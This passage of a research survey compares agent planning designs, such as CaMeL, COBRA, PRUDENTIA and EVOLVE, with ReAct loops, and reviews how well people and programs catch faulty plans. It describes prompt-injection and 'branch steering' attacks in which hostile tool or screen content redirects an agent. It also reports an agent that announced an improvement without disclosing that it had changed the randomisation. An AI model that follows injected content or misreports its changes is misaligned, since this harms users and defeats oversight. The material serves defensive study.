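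This rule might let an attacker's text in a tool result influence the revision, which CaMeL's design prevents, but the revised plan still couldn't pay a stranger. The same check would work for each new round of calls in LLMCompiler.

The protection this rule offers depends on how strict the approved limits are. A forged invoice for 1,990 euros would pass, although the money would go to the real Acme. If the owner had approved payments of up to 50,000 euros to any account, the software would rarely need to ask for approval and would offer little protection.

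### Writing the branches in advance

A planner can avoid replanning by writing the alternatives into the original plan. The Acme search could find one invoice, several or none, and the plan could include steps for each case. But with three outcomes at each of five points in a plan, there are up to 3⁵ = 243 paths. If the branches rejoin after each point, the planner has to write only 15 alternatives, but a reviewer still has to consider how they combine.

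*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth. It adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program that repeatedly observes the screen, tests a prediction about it (such as that a login page is open), and takes the matching branch.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Computer-use tasks |
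|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Conditional branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in a computer-use plan never ran, because they dealt with situations that didn't arise. Vague tasks were worse, because when the request doesn't describe the starting state, the planner has to allow for exponentially more branches.

The method worked better than one might expect, but it often needed several attempts. The largest test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 109 tasks, apparently ones the model had solved in the ordinary step-by-step way. The plan-first version solved 31 of them on a single attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. Foerster and colleagues note that people could inspect and approve these plans before execution. However, a reviewer would have to read more than 200 lines of code, much of which would never run.

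An attacker can also exploit the branches written into a plan. Foerster and colleagues found that misleading content on the screen could direct an agent into a branch that served the attacker, which they call branch steering. Two kinds of cross-check didn't reliably prevent it.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) responds by giving each branch its own limits. Its system, COBRA, requires each observation to have an expected type, such as a price or a date, and ordinary code uses the observed value to choose the branch. A branch's limits apply only while the agent is in that branch. In the Acme plan, the branch for an invoice above 2,000 euros could permit a message to the owner but no payment. If a limit needs a value that the plan lacks, COBRA asks the user for it before the run starts. Untrusted content can't trigger more questions later.

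### Who writes the policies

Somebody has to write the limits these systems enforce. The CaMeL paper, in a passage Willison quotes, concedes that users have to "codify and specify security policies and maintain them". Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds such rules hard to think through, so he is wary of any design that expects ordinary users to do it.

Asking a model to write the rules is risky, at least with small models. *CapLite* (2026) tested 15 open models and found that mistakes in the programs and policies they wrote carried over into enforcement, letting some attacks through and blocking some legitimate tasks. Larger models within the tested range did no better. CapLite itself takes its policy from the tools' schemas and its permitted values from the user's request, so no model has to write either. It stopped every attack in the tests and used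 18% as many tokens as CaMeL. But its task success under attack was 21 points below that of an undefended agent, and the user has to confirm any sensitive value that the request didn't state. The Acme request states no account number, so the owner would probably have to confirm it every month.

*ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's extra token use to writing a program for each task, rewriting it after errors, and making separate model calls to process untrusted text.

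### Fewer and better questions

Limits that trigger too many questions would bring back the problem of approval by habit. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose measuring the questions together with task success. For a set of *n* tasks:

```
TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k human approvals each) / n
```

They use this measure to correct an unfair comparison. Earlier studies reported that strict policies reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Those studies counted a protected agent as failing whenever it needed an approval (TCR@0), but compared it with an unprotected agent that could do anything, as if a person had approved every call. In practice, many products ask for approval before important actions. An agent that tracks data can ask less often, because it needs approval only for calls that break a policy.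 Even a basic version reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues also built PRUDENTIA, an agent that takes the policies into account when it plans. It can ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each call that depends on it. In their example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, and the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy instead of approving ten calls separately. PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals on AgentDojo than FIDES, the system it extends.

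One decision about whether to vouch for an email deserves more attention than ten about routine calls, and the user may be more likely to give it that attention. But a careless decision could also do more harm, because a user who vouches for an email without reading it carefully also vouches for any instruction hidden in it. The study can't show which effect is larger, because it counted the approvals an agent would need and assumed that a person would grant them.

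### Recording the adjustments

Some departures don't break any limit but still change what a result means. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (October 2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues propose that agents record and review material adjustments to their plans. They added a review system for research tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a tool has failed or the agent has recorded a material adjustment, the system starts a review before the agent finishes its response. The agent then compares what it did with the original plan, looking for changes to the data, methods, randomisation, budgets and validation. It must examine the code and execution records and decide whether each change needs further testing, disclosure or the user's approval.

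In one case, the agent had to compare a new search method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. The planned way of running the experiment hit a Windows permission error, so the agent switched to a simpler one. The replacement used a single random-number generator for all the problems, while the baseline had used a separate one for each. Without the review system, the agent reported an improvement on 22 problems and mentioned the switch, but not the change in randomisation. With the review system, the agent found the change, told the user, restored the original method and ran the experiment again.

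A list of permitted tools would not have caught this, since both versions ran the same kind of code. The evidence is thin, however, because Sun and colleagues compared only five cases, with one run of each version. The agent also judges its own changes only at the end of its response, which is too late to stop a payment, though a research report could still be corrected.

Reviews like this can also produce many unnecessary warnings. In a separate test on records of real coding sessions, Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 cases that called for disclosure and 50 that didn't. With the same evidence-gathering method, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the cases that called for disclosure and 16% of the others. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, so its warnings would do very little to help a user decide which changes to check.

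## Does planning before seeing results lower task success?

CaMeL fails some tasks because its planner commits to a program before seeing any data. If fixed plans failed too often, few developers would use them, leaving few complete plans to review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice to plan first when the task is well defined and the tools are known, and to use an interleaved loop when each result determines the next step.

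On this account, the Acme plan should work in an ordinary month, because the planner can predict all four calls and each tool returns what the next one needs. It should fail if the search returns two invoices.

An interleaved loop has its own weakness. The model makes a new choice at every step and can get any of them wrong. A rough calculation shows how the two risks compare. Suppose each result matches the planner's expectations with probability *q*, and one surprise ruins a fixed plan. A loop recovers from a fraction *r* of surprises, but at each step it has a probability *e* of making a mistake that a planner would have avoided. The chances of finishing *n* calls are then:

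```
Fixed plan:  q^n
Loop:        [ (1 - e) x (q + (1 - q) x r) ]^n
```

Suppose a task takes 20 calls. A loop that chooses each call after seeing the last result recovers from half of unexpected results (*r* = 0.5), but has a 2% chance of making an error at each step (*e* = 0.02). If results match expectations 99% of the time, the fixed plan succeeds in 82% of runs and the loop in 60%. If they match 90% of the time, the fixed plan succeeds in 12% and the loop in 24%. These values are invented, and real steps aren't independent, but which approach does better can depend on how often results match expectations. A fair experiment would have to vary that rate while keeping everything else the same, and none of the recent studies does this.

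### Why an agent could always copy a planner

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, from October 2026, comes closest to answering this question. It uses 50 tasks in five areas, including stacking blocks, delivering parcels and assigning hospital patients to beds. Ten are impossible. Each task has a hidden formal model that determines which actions are allowed at any moment and whether the goal has been reached.

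In the offline condition, a language model reads a description of the task and writes a complete plan. In the online condition, the same model uses tools, some of which only look things up while others change the state of the task. A single forbidden action ends the run.

The paper proves that for any offline planner, there is an online agent using the same model that does at least as well. The agent works as follows:

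1. It makes four look-up calls, for the task overview, the objects, the possible actions and the current state. Together these contain everything in the offline description.
2. It runs the offline planner on that information, without acting.
3. It carries out the plan's actions in order and submits the result.

This works because the task starts in the same state in both conditions and every action has one fixed effect, so a plan that is valid offline is also valid online. The agent also needs enough calls. If *c* is the number of look-ups, |*π*| the length of the plan and *K* the limit on calls, the condition is:

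```
c + |π| + 1  ≤  K,     where K = max(20, 3 x length of the shortest plan)
```

The longest task needs 63 actions. An agent copying the shortest plan would use 68 calls out of a permitted 189.

The agents in the experiment did much worse than the proof shows is possible. The table gives success on the 40 solvable tasks.

| Model | Plan from a single prompt | Best of six planning methods | ReAct |
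|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

No other agent design beat ReAct with any of the models. The largest gap was 77.5% against 40.0%, or 31 tasks against 16. This comparison somewhat favours planning because it uses the best of six methods. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o's lead was 17.5 points.

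The agents could check the current state but rarely did, averaging 0.5 checks and 5.8 actions per run. About two-thirds of their runs on solvable tasks ended with a forbidden action. The offline planners couldn't check anything either, so the lack of checks doesn't explain why the agents did worse. The paper suggests that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had worked out a complete plan.

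The study nearly isolates the timing of planning because the models, tasks and rules were the same in both conditions. The main difference is that the planner received the full description, while the agent had to fetch it. All four models are old, and the researchers deliberately left out models trained for long reasoning. They ran each combination once.

The results fit the first half of the usual advice. Nothing in these tasks is hidden or random, so a planner can foresee every step. The results don't show what happens when a tool returns something unexpected.

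The results are also encouraging for using a program to review plans before they run. With GPT-4o's best method, 32 of the 40 plans contained only allowed actions, and 31 of those reached the goal. A checker that knew the rules could therefore have rejected eight of the nine failed plans before the first action. But this requires a complete model of the environment, which a firm rarely has for its own mailbox and bank.

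### Household robots with faulty memories

Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) got the opposite ranking in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, a study from the same month. A simulated robot did seven household jobs, such as fetching water or delivering a meal. The researchers varied what the robot remembered and what was in the house. In one case, the robot remembered a jug on the dining table, but the jug was in the fridge.

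They compared three designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

- **ReAct** chose one robot skill at a time, such as picking up an object.
- **VLM-TAMP** had the model write intermediate goals as logical statements. A conventional planning program, with hand-written rules for each skill, then worked out a sequence of skills to reach them. If the robot ran into difficulty, the program replanned or the model revised the goals.
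- **Tru-POMDP** kept a weighted list of guesses about what the user wanted and where unseen objects were. After each action, it dropped the guesses that the new observations contradicted, then searched through possible futures for the next action.

Each design had 450 attempts. ReAct completed the whole job in 45% of them, VLM-TAMP in 32% and Tru-POMDP in 33%.

Both planners changed their plans during the run, so the result isn't evidence against fixed plans. The study compares three ways of adapting and doesn't isolate the timing of planning. Some failures also had little to do with timing. In 17.8% of its attempts, Tru-POMDP produced no usable guesses and stopped before doing anything. Without those attempts, its success rate rises to about 40%.

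ReAct's score fell the most when the robot's memories were wrong, although the usual advice implies that an interleaved loop like ReAct should cope best with wrong information. Each score below is the share of the job completed, multiplied by a penalty for using more actions than a person did.

| Robot's memory | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Incomplete | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
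| Outdated | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

ReAct was still ahead in every row, but its lead was largest when the robot already knew where everything was. Hiding objects in closed containers also hurt ReAct more than the planners. When an object was missing altogether, ReAct sometimes kept returning to places it had already searched.

Much of the disagreement between the two October studies may come from how they handled mistakes. In 46% of ReAct's attempts, the robot tried something it couldn't yet do, such as picking up an object before going to it. The robot could recover from this, but in the formal planning tests a mistake of that kind ended the run. Loops should therefore do better at tasks where a bad call only returns an error, such as a search, than at tasks where a bad call moves money.

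VLM-TAMP's most common failure was stopping after it had run its sequence of skills, with part of the job unfinished, because completing the sequence didn't trigger a check of the overall goal. A fixed plan could fail in the same way. For example, all four calls in an Acme plan could be reported as successful even though the wrong invoice was paid.

### A static plan on a hard puzzle

In *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026) tested a static plan on versions of a classic puzzle in which a monkey has to move and climb boxes to reach a banana. Some versions break assumptions planners usually rely on. In one, the monkey can't see a box's dimensions from a distance. In another, a box may collapse when the monkey climbs on it, and it then stays lower for the rest of the attempt.

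The static-plan agent, MLDT, breaks the task into a hierarchy of steps at the start and never revises that plan. The researchers compared it with ReAct, a Basic agent that observes and acts without a plan or separate reasoning, and their own agent, PlanORN, which can reason, take notes and request a new plan at any time. Each agent had 100 attempts at each version. The paper doesn't name the language model.

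| Version of the puzzle | Basic | MLDT | ReAct | PlanORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, hidden dimensions and collapsing boxes | 97% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Medium, hidden dimensions and collapsing boxes | 3% | 12% | 68% | 89% |
| Hard, no assumptions broken | 0% | 0% | 53% | 66% |
| Hard, hidden dimensions | 0% | 0% | 50% | 56% |
| Hard, collapsing boxes | 0% | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Hard, hidden dimensions and collapsing boxes | 0% | 0% | 18% | 32% |

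Jia and colleagues say that MLDT's success fell to nearly zero when planning assumptions were broken, and they blame the static plan. The table doesn't support this explanation. MLDT did very well on the easy version with both assumptions broken but scored zero on the hard version with neither broken. The Basic agent, which had no plan, failed on the same versions as MLDT. The lack of reasoning during the run is a more likely cause, since ReAct reasons before every action and PlanORN can do so when needed.

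MLDT did stop much sooner than ReAct. On the hard version with collapsing boxes, it averaged 27 steps and 62 seconds per attempt, compared with 107 steps and 1,542 seconds for ReAct. Stopping a failing attempt early can be useful if the user can then step in, but the Basic agent stopped after 26 steps, so planning may not be the reason MLDT stopped early.

MLDT's plan is also advisory. The model keeps the plan in its context but picks each action after seeing the current state, so the experiment provides little evidence about a binding list of calls. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) has the same limitation, because a separate executor chose the actions during the run. It found that agents on difficult web tasks gave more consistent results with static plans than with plans they could update. The updating agents often repeated actions, lost track of their progress or marked steps as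 finished too early. This goes against the usual advice to update plans on websites because they are hard to predict.

### Faster graphs in KAIJU

*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes a system that, like LLMCompiler, runs a planned graph of tool calls in parallel. Its three modes differ in how often a model looks at the results and changes the graph. Reflect does so after each group of calls that can run together, nReflect after a set number of calls, and Orchestrator after every call.

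The researchers compared these modes with ReAct on 40 queries, ten in each category. The table shows average times in seconds.

| Type of query | Reflect | nReflect | Orchestrator | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Targeted | 14.9 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.3 |
| Complex | 18.9 | 9.5 | 33.5 | 28.9 |
| Computational | 30.7 | 25.2 | 45.5 | 43.7 |

nReflect was faster than ReAct on everything except simple queries, while Orchestrator was slower throughout. All three graph modes returned an answer to each of the ten computational queries, which concerned current planetary positions. ReAct returned nothing for two of them after filling its context with tool results. The paper reports how long these answers were but not how many were correct.

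It does measure accuracy on 127 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Reflect answered 20 correctly (15.7%) and ReAct 16 (12.6%). The entire difference comes from the 19 hardest questions, of which Reflect got four right and ReAct none. Both scores are very low, although Guerin and Guerin point out that the exact-match scoring rejected some long responses that contained the right answer.

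The comparison doesn't isolate the timing of planning. ReAct used GPT-4.1 for every step, whereas the graph modes used it only to plan and used the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini for later reviews. The graph modes also gave the model less text at each stage. The speed results fit the usual advice that parallel plans help most when a query needs several independent searches, as LLMCompiler's tests showed in 2023.

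These results don't show that a reviewer could have approved the plan first. In the paper's main example, a user asks for five checks on a computer, including a search for security flaws in its kernel version. The planner first wrote one tool call, and nine more were added during later reviews of the results. The run took 41.8 seconds, compared with 64.5 for ReAct, but someone approving the initial plan would have seen only one of the ten calls.

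Guerin and Guerin also count it as a fault when an agent stops to ask the user a question. When ReAct lacked a Python package it needed for a calculation, it asked for permission to install it. The graph system can't ask such questions, so it tried other methods until one worked. That is convenient for astronomy, but an agent that can't make a payment should probably ask before trying another way.

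### The VReAct pilot

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) reports the largest difference of the five studies, but its evidence is the weakest. Of the 12 runs that executed a plan, one was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. The runs covered only five questions, each requiring the agent to connect four facts from a set of 20 paragraphs, and used a small 8-billion-parameter model.

The 27 runs weren't independent either. Afoud and Wu ran most of the questions twice with randomness turned off and report that the second pass repeated the first exactly. But one planning set-up has one correct answer in ten runs, and two identical passes over five questions would give an even number. The comparison also leaves out 20 runs that had none of the paper's automatic checks, 10 with a plan and 10 without, all of which failed.

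The agent had 12 steps whether or not it used a plan, which made planning harder. A plan with four parts left three steps for each, just enough to search, read a paragraph and answer, so one failed search could make the whole run fail. Each part was also a plain-language subtask that a ReAct loop carried out, so the study didn't test a fixed list of tool calls.

The questions fit the usual explanation, because each answer determines the next search. But the only failed plan the paper shows in full had a fault that a reviewer could have found before it ran. Its second subtask looked for a navigator, but its third treated that result as a region and looked for whoever had explored it, so the plan couldn't work as written. The agent followed it anyway. The third subtask returned James Cook, and the agent then ran out of steps without giving a final answer. A program could have rejected the plan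 before any of it ran by checking whether each subtask would return the type of result the next one needed.

Afoud and Wu also tested some larger models informally. Without the automatic checks, agents with a planner consistently did better than agents without one, the reverse of the pilot's main result.

### Newer and specially trained models

A limited search found no study that isolates the effect of planning before seeing results on a frontier model released in 2026. Muriki and colleagues used a 2026 model, but they chose it as a compromise between accuracy, cost and speed, and both of their planners could replan. Some of the task losses measured with CaMeL come from strong recent models, but CaMeL also stops the planner from reading tool results, which may cause part of the loss.

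*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) gives some idea of the trend, using slightly older models. It tests whether models can write a whole plan and, separately, whether they can choose the next step. It repeats both tests with extra tools that the task doesn't need.

| Model | Whole plan | Whole plan, extra tools | Next step | Next step, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 21.4% | 73.3% | 69.6% |
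| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 55.4% | 85.3% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 67.0% | 86.7% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2% | 69.9% | 80.0% | 82.9% |

The two tests use different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much planning early lowers success. The newer models are far better than GPT-4o at writing whole plans, but their advantage in choosing the next step is much smaller. Results from GPT-4o and older models may therefore make plan-first designs look weaker than they are today. Extra tools still reduced the newer models' whole-plan scores by 7 to 22 points, as they had reduced ReWOO's accuracy on GPT-3.5. A developer could avoid some of that loss by showing the planner only the tools relevant to the request.

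Training can also change which approach works better. *HiPER* (2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the household game ALFWorld. Before training, the model succeeded 8.3% of the time with a ReAct prompt and 2.9% with a prompt that asked it to plan and then execute. After the researchers trained the model with each prompt by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, the planning prompt was ahead by 13.1 points with one training method and 4.4 with another. They changed only the prompt, so the software didn't force the model to follow its plan. The untrained model may have done worse with the planning prompt because it was too small to follow the new instructions well, as *HiPER* suggests, and not because of planning itself.

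## Do reviewers find the faults in a plan?

Even a good planner sometimes writes a bad plan, and upfront review helps only if the reviewer can tell bad plans from good ones. Two rates measure this. The detection rate is the share of faulty plans that a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans that a reviewer rejects. The detection rate means little on its own, because a reviewer who rejected every plan would score 100%.

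The most direct evidence about people comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), which had 248 crowdworkers work with an agent on six everyday tasks and recorded which of the agent's plans they trusted.

### Six plans, three of them faulty

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. It wrote each plan as numbered prose steps, then turned each main step into one tool call. The calls ran in a simulation, so no real money moved.

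The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. Two groups could edit the plan before the run by changing, adding, deleting or splitting steps, and the other two had to accept it as written. One group in each pair checked every call during the run and could approve it, ask for a different one or write their own. For the other group in each pair, the agent ran the calls automatically.

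Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5 and combined the two judgements into a measure of calibrated trust:

```
calibrated trust  =  1   if the person trusts a plan rated 5
                  =  1   if the person distrusts a plan rated below 5
                  =  0   otherwise
```

A group's average is the share of its members who judged the plan correctly. The table shows the lowest and highest averages among the four groups. For people who could edit the plan, the rating applies to the edited version.

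| Task | Fault in the agent's plan | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Both exchanges are in one main step, so only one runs | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step looks up the full card number | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| Book a television repair | The last step matches none of the available tools | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Set alarms for the week | None | 0.80 to 0.97 |
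| Book a return flight | None | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Most people trusted the faulty plans. The high scores on the correct plans aren't evidence of good judgement, because somebody who trusted every plan would score 1 on those three and 0 on the others. That person would average 0.50, the same as the average across the whole study.

The two groups that couldn't edit allow the clearest comparison, since everyone in them judged the same plans. The paper's averages imply that these people distrusted about 13% of the faulty plans and about 13% of the correct ones, so their verdicts would not have helped anyone tell good plans from bad. Approval by habit probably doesn't explain this, since there were only six plans.

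Some of the trust was reasonable, because participants had to say whether the plan would lead to a correct result, and the faulty credit card plan did so in 66% to 78% of cases. Trust in the currency plan is harder to excuse. Of the participants who couldn't edit that plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, though it never produced a correct result without edits.

The fault in the currency plan is easy to overlook in prose because the plan mentions both exchanges, and a reader has to remember from the tutorial that each main step becomes a single call. In a tool plan, the same fault would appear as one exchange call where the user had asked for two exchanges. That might be easier for a person to notice, and a program could count the calls. People might do better with call graphs than they did in this study, but the study doesn't test that.

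### What people changed

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. On the currency task, editing raised the plan's average rating from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other, and the share of correct results rose from zero to 10% and 13%. Fixing the plan required splitting one step into two, but participants used the split button least often of the three editing buttons, with 126 splits across all the tasks, compared with 183 additions and 394 deletions.

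On most other tasks, editing made the plans worse. The average rating fell on the repair plan and on all three correct plans, and the overall average fell from 3.8 to 3.6 and 3.7. Editing did the most harm on the alarm task, where the share of correct results among people whose calls ran automatically fell from 95% without editing to 75% with it.

Editing also increased mental demand and frustration. It lowered people's confidence in the plans, but they were no better at judging which plans to trust. One participant found planning hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

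Checking individual calls helped with a problem that nobody could have found in the plan. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but during the run the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request. The trips came out right 3% to 6% of the time when the calls ran automatically, and 22% or 23% of the time when people checked each call.

### Sound plans that still failed

In 717 cases across the study, the agent had a plan with the top rating. In 235 of them, about a third, the result was still wrong. He and colleagues identified three causes:

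- **Wrong arguments (48.9%).** The agent chose the right tool but gave it at least one wrong value.
- **Invalid actions (48.5%).** The agent failed to produce a usable call at some step.
- **Wrong action (2.6%).** The agent called a different tool from the one the task needed.

Even a perfect reviewer of the prose plans could not have prevented these failures, because the agent chose the tools and arguments only after the review. A tool plan would show some of these errors before the run, but not errors in the values that fill its placeholders.

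The results may not apply to everybody who reviews plans. Crowdworkers in a simulation had little to lose beyond a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. A business owner about to pay a real invoice would probably read more carefully and know more about the task. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* found that newer models write better plans, so reviewers would meet fewer faults, but the ones that remained might be harder to spot.

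The study also can't separate the effect of a fault from the effect of the task, because all three faulty plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, and all three correct plans were for safer ones. If the higher risk made people more cautious, they might catch even fewer of the faulty plans for everyday tasks. None of the faults would have sent money or data to a stranger, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a dangerous call.

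### Drawing the run as a graph

A better display might help reviewers more than an editing tool does. However, the experiments on this used finished runs, where reviewers can inspect the results as well as the steps, while someone reviewing a plan has only the steps.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, came closest to testing a call graph. Their software, Trace2Flow, draws the record of a finished run as a graph, with a box for each operation and arrows for the data passed between them. The reviewer can open a box to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether runs had succeeded, sometimes with the graph and sometimes with only the chat, which contained the prompt, a progress checklist and the final output.

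Participants reached the right verdict in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it, though how much the graph helped depended on the error.

| Error in the run | Correct verdicts without the graph | Correct verdicts with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Relevant and irrelevant articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
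| No step wrote the non-fiction books to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph helped most with the swapped destinations, which a reader could see by following two arrows. The missing step was also easy to spot, and one participant remarked, "There should be a third branch." The last error was a missing dependency, with no arrow from the old reviews to the step that chose which reviews to save. Readers could notice this from the graph, but four of the six people who had it missed the error.

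A tool plan would show the last three errors before the run, because they concern calls and arrows, but not the first, which depends on what one CV contains. The account number on a forged Acme invoice is the same kind of problem.

Two of the errors came from the prompt rather than the agent. In one, the prompt mixed up the destinations of the articles, and the agent followed it. Participants could detect this because they had read a description of the workplace task. A program that compared the plan only with the user's prompt would have missed this error. People therefore have one clear advantage as reviewers, because they may know what they meant to ask for.

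Participants did best when they compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output. Those who did this with the graph available were right in 11 of 13 sessions. Those who looked at both the graph and the output without comparing them were right in 4 of 8, and the two who relied on the graph alone were both wrong. The participants who made comparisons may have done better because they were more careful in general. But the pattern is discouraging for upfront review, because there is no output to compare with the graph before the plan runs.

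Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who judged every run "wrong" would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show whether the graph also caused more false alarms.

### When a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

A second set of experiments, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, was less favourable to graphs. Twelve employees of a technology firm used three experimental displays to check answers that Magentic-UI had found on the web: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written explanation linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions.

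When the answer was wrong, participants gave the right verdict 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the checklist. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A plan describes only a process, so its reviewers could easily make the same mistake.

The two studies may disagree because they used different errors. Wu and colleagues' graph helped most when the error changed the graph's structure, but a web search can follow sensible steps and still read the wrong price. The comparison of the three displays is also weak, because each display had its own three tasks, only two of them with wrong answers. Some of the difference may therefore come from the tasks.

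The researchers then built a new display that linked the checklist to the full record of the run and tested it on twelve other employees. Each person judged four answers with the new display and four with a version of the normal one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Normal display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
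| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display made people faster at finding errors but didn't help them find more. With it, participants gave two more correct verdicts out of 48. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two additional correct verdicts came from fewer false alarms. However, when people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display. With only twelve participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

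The researchers suggest that green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A planner's explanation of its own plan has the same weakness, because the model that made the mistake also writes the argument for it.

### Defects that pass the checks

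Many agent systems run automatic checks before a person looks at the work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what people do when such checks pass but the work is still wrong. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the checks fail visibly, and in two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

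Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Even so, they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A firm therefore couldn't rely on reviewers to say when they were unsure.

The time people spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had resolved the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the difference may be the time needed to make the repair. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that knowing the subject matters more for reviewers than knowing the tool.

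A recent failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real drop may be smaller. If attention fades this quickly, it matters for plan review, because a reviewer will usually see many sound plans between faulty ones.

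These participants reviewed code rather than plans, and they could run and test it. But a tool plan can also have silent defects. If the plan mistakenly searched the mail for last month's Acme invoice, it could still pass a program's checks on its payment and email, and the owner might not read it closely because it had passed.

### Programs that judge whole plans

Programs such as the source-to-outlet check and CaMeLoT's model checker can find only the faults that their labels or rules cover. CaMeLoT's perfect score in its main test doesn't show how many faults it would find in ordinary plans, because its developers wrote both the faults and the rules.

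A language model can judge a plan without a rule for each fault, but it can also reject sound plans. The automatic plan judge in Afoud and Wu's VReAct pilot rejected all five plans, which made it useless for deciding which to run.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, combine the two approaches. Their system, EVOLVE, reads the user's request and the agent's intended sequence of actions, and then gives a verdict of safe or unsafe on the whole sequence. It works in four stages:

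1. A language model looks for risks in the sequence. If it finds one that needs a closer check, it writes a short Python program to test for it.
2. A second component searches a library of earlier programs. If it finds a similar one, it merges the two.
3. The software runs the program in an isolated environment, together with the planned actions.
4. Another model checks the program for security flaws and gives the final verdict. The software repairs faulty programs before it adds them to the library, and it can also revise an unsafe sequence.

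The fourth-stage audit was necessary. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o as the underlying models, more than 20% of the programs initially contained security flaws, according to a language model that assessed them.

The researchers tested EVOLVE on three benchmarks with four underlying models. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe cases that are detected).

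```
F1  =  2 x precision x recall / (precision + recall)
```

EVOLVE scored between 0.86 and 0.92 throughout, ahead of the four other systems in the comparison. Some of those did well on one benchmark and badly on another. ShieldAgent, a model trained to judge agents' behaviour, scored 0.83 on R-Judge and 0.18 on AgentHarm. A developer should therefore test an automatic reviewer on the kind of plans it will judge.

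F1 alone doesn't give the false-alarm rate, but we can estimate it using precision and the number of safe and unsafe cases. On R-Judge, which has 301 unsafe and 270 safe cases, EVOLVE with DeepSeek had a precision of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.91. These figures imply that it detected about 92% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe ones.

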